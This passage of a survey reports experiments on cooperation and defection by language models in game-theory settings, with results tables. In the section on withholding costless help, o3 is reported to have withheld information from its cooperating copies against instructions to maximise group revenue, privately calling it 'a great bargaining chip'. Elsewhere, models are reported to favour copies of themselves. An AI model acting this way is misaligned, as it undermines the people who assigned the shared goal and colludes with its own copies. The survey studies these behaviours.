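De Melo, Feng and colleagues reported similar variety among newer models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026). Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. In the last round, the models' behaviour ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection.

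These reasoning models also cooperated almost uniformly in a "harmony game", in which cooperating always earns the player more. The older models without built-in reasoning did so less reliably. This fits the idea that reasoning helps models choose the action that earns them more, whether that is cooperating or defecting. But de Melo and colleagues note that the two generations also differ in size, training data and safety training.

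### Why another survey found defection

In *CoopEval*, also from April 2026, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues found seemingly the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which they tested with and without reasoning, consistently defected in four one-shot dilemmas. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated, about half the time, and it too usually free-rode in the public goods game.

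Tewolde and colleagues conclude that models can defect without reasoning. They suggest that developers may now train all their models on written reasoning, including those that answer directly. The evidence for defection without reasoning is weaker than it seems, because they told Qwen3-30B to reason step by step. Only one of the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and no other model, had to decide without writing anything first.

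Results for the two models that appear in both surveys suggest that the surveys do not really conflict. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 56.8% and 69.0% of the time in Affonso's repeated games but defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games. Tewolde and colleagues had also told every model to maximise its own points. When they kept that instruction but let the models play repeatedly, cooperation largely returned. Repetition therefore explains much of the difference, and the instruction may explain some of the rest.

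A single cooperation rate describes a model poorly because, even among repeated games, the set-up can affect cooperation more than the choice of model does. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 19.9% of the time in Affonso's survey, but 100% of the time in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, when it answered without reasoning. Liu and colleagues had it play copies of itself with no fixed last round, while Affonso announced a last round and used many kinds of opponent.

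Cooperation also depends on what the prompt tells a model about its partner. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026) gave nine models a score for how similar they were to their partner in a prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity, cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated at 100%. The GPT model defected at every level. Claude's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the similarity score was 80%, then fell to zero.

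A player may cooperate with a near copy out of self-interest, because if both are bound to make the same choice, each does better by cooperating. Theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since defecting is still the dominant choice.

### Rules that restored cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues also tested whether changing the rules could make self-interested models cooperate. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned 2 points each and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 3 and the partner nothing. They added one of four kinds of rule:

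- With repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round. By the earlier formula, cooperation can pay for a selfish player when this probability is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 0.5.
- With reputation, players changed partners each round but could see a partner's recent record. In one version they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- With mediation, players could let a mediator choose for them. A mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegated, but defect for a player whose partner had not.
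- With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on their choices. If a lone defector had to pay the cooperator 2 points, defecting on a cooperator would earn 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector would earn 2 instead of nothing. Cooperating would then be the dominant choice.

The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved across the four games, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

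| Added rule | Six models equally common | After selection for higher earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 32% | – |
| Reputation, records of earlier partners too | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Results varied widely between games, so the ranking of repetition and mediation is uncertain. Reputation clearly did worse than the others, and giving models more information about the past did not help. The models even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet.

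Selection for higher payoffs reduced cooperation in the original games but raised it almost to the maximum under the new rules. In the original games, models that cooperated earned less than those that exploited them. Under mediation, weaker models such as GPT-4o earned less because they often failed to delegate even when delegating would have raised their payoffs. The models usually justified their choices by self-interest, so reasoning about payoffs can support cooperation under suitable rules.

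### How newer models treat each other

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026), Perrault and Wilder tested three newer models, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. Each model chose between packages of tasks that paid credits to itself and to another model. As in a dictator game, the other model had no choice to make.

Fable valued credits for nearly any other model as highly as its own, whether or not future partners would see its choices. Sol valued them equally only when the prompt described the other model as a copy of Sol or as having similar goals. Sol and GLM gave more when future partners would see their choices, which suggests they gave partly to protect their reputation.

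Sol and GLM became much less generous, and Fable began to favour copies of itself over other models, when the prompt defined success as the average number of credits a model earned over many runs. An instruction about what counts as success may therefore account for some of the defection in *CoopEval*. Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can dramatically alter current models' behaviour, so their results may not carry over to other settings.

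### Withholding help that costs nothing

Some models fail to cooperate even when they have nothing to gain by defecting. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (April 2026) had ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. A copy could ask for a piece or send one without penalty, and it kept any piece it sent. Every copy had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

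The researchers also ran two other versions. In one, software requested every missing piece, so the models mainly had to share. In the other, software answered every request, so the models only had to ask for pieces and submit tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a proportion of what perfect players achieved.

| | Normal play | Software sends requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
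| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 did far worse than the less capable o3-mini in normal play. When o3 did not have to answer requests, it completed almost as many tasks as perfect players, so its main problem was sharing. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared well but was poor at asking for pieces and submitting tasks.

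The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. In normal play it answered 94.6% of requests, yet it completed far fewer tasks when software sent the requests. Unwillingness to share would not explain why extra requests made it do worse. The large number of requests may have confused it.

Reasoning about payoffs cannot explain why a model would withhold information here. Unlike cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, sending a piece of information did not change the sender's own revenue, so a selfish player had no direct reason to send it or to keep it. A player who followed the instructions and cared about the group's revenue would always have sent it.

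A model might still withhold information if it mistook the task for a bargaining game or tried to beat the others. Yadav and colleagues found talk of withholding or leverage in 39.3% of the private notes that o3 wrote before acting, and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Hiding some information, including the other copies' revenues, raised o3's output by 22% and GPT-5-mini's by 49%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. The increases are consistent with o3 and GPT-5-mini trying to beat the other copies.

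A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, but o3 still completed only about half as many tasks as perfect players. Explicitly telling GPT-5-mini to ask for what it needed, send what others asked for and submit finished tasks roughly doubled its output.

Yadav and colleagues report that general capability did not predict performance, with a correlation of 0.16. But they tested only eight models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The experiment shows that a capable model can fail to help, but not whether more capable models generally help less.

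### Contributing when nothing is at risk

Models can also contribute when it does no good. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested five models in a collective-risk dilemma, a game devised to study cooperation on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, they lose it all with a probability stated in the prompt.

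If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes and the probability of disaster is *p*, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. Meeting the target therefore gives the group a higher average only if *p* is above one half, and contributing helps nobody when *p* is zero.

The table shows average contributions by groups of copies of each model. The prompt for the last three columns used neutral wording and stated that only the player's own payoff mattered.

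| Contribution (of 40 units) | Original prompt, no risk | Selfish goal, no risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. Neutral wording alone made little difference. Stating the selfish goal stopped most of the wasted contributions in three of those four, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk. Caution cannot explain contributions when there is no risk, although an extremely cautious player might contribute a full share at 10% risk.

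With the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk, even though in separate questions they mostly identified which of two strategies had the higher payoff at each level of risk. Similarly, the Polish students' exam marks in game theory had little relation to their contributions.

Huynh and colleagues suggest that models may default to an equal split, which they work out from the target. Most of the models adjusted their contributions to what their partners did, but hardly at all to the level of risk. Contributions can therefore be a misleading measure of cooperation. Grok 4.20 contributed the most and its groups always reached the target, but they kept contributing afterwards. With the original prompt, its players ended with an average of 5 units, the least of the five models, while the best possible average across all levels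 of risk was 25.5.
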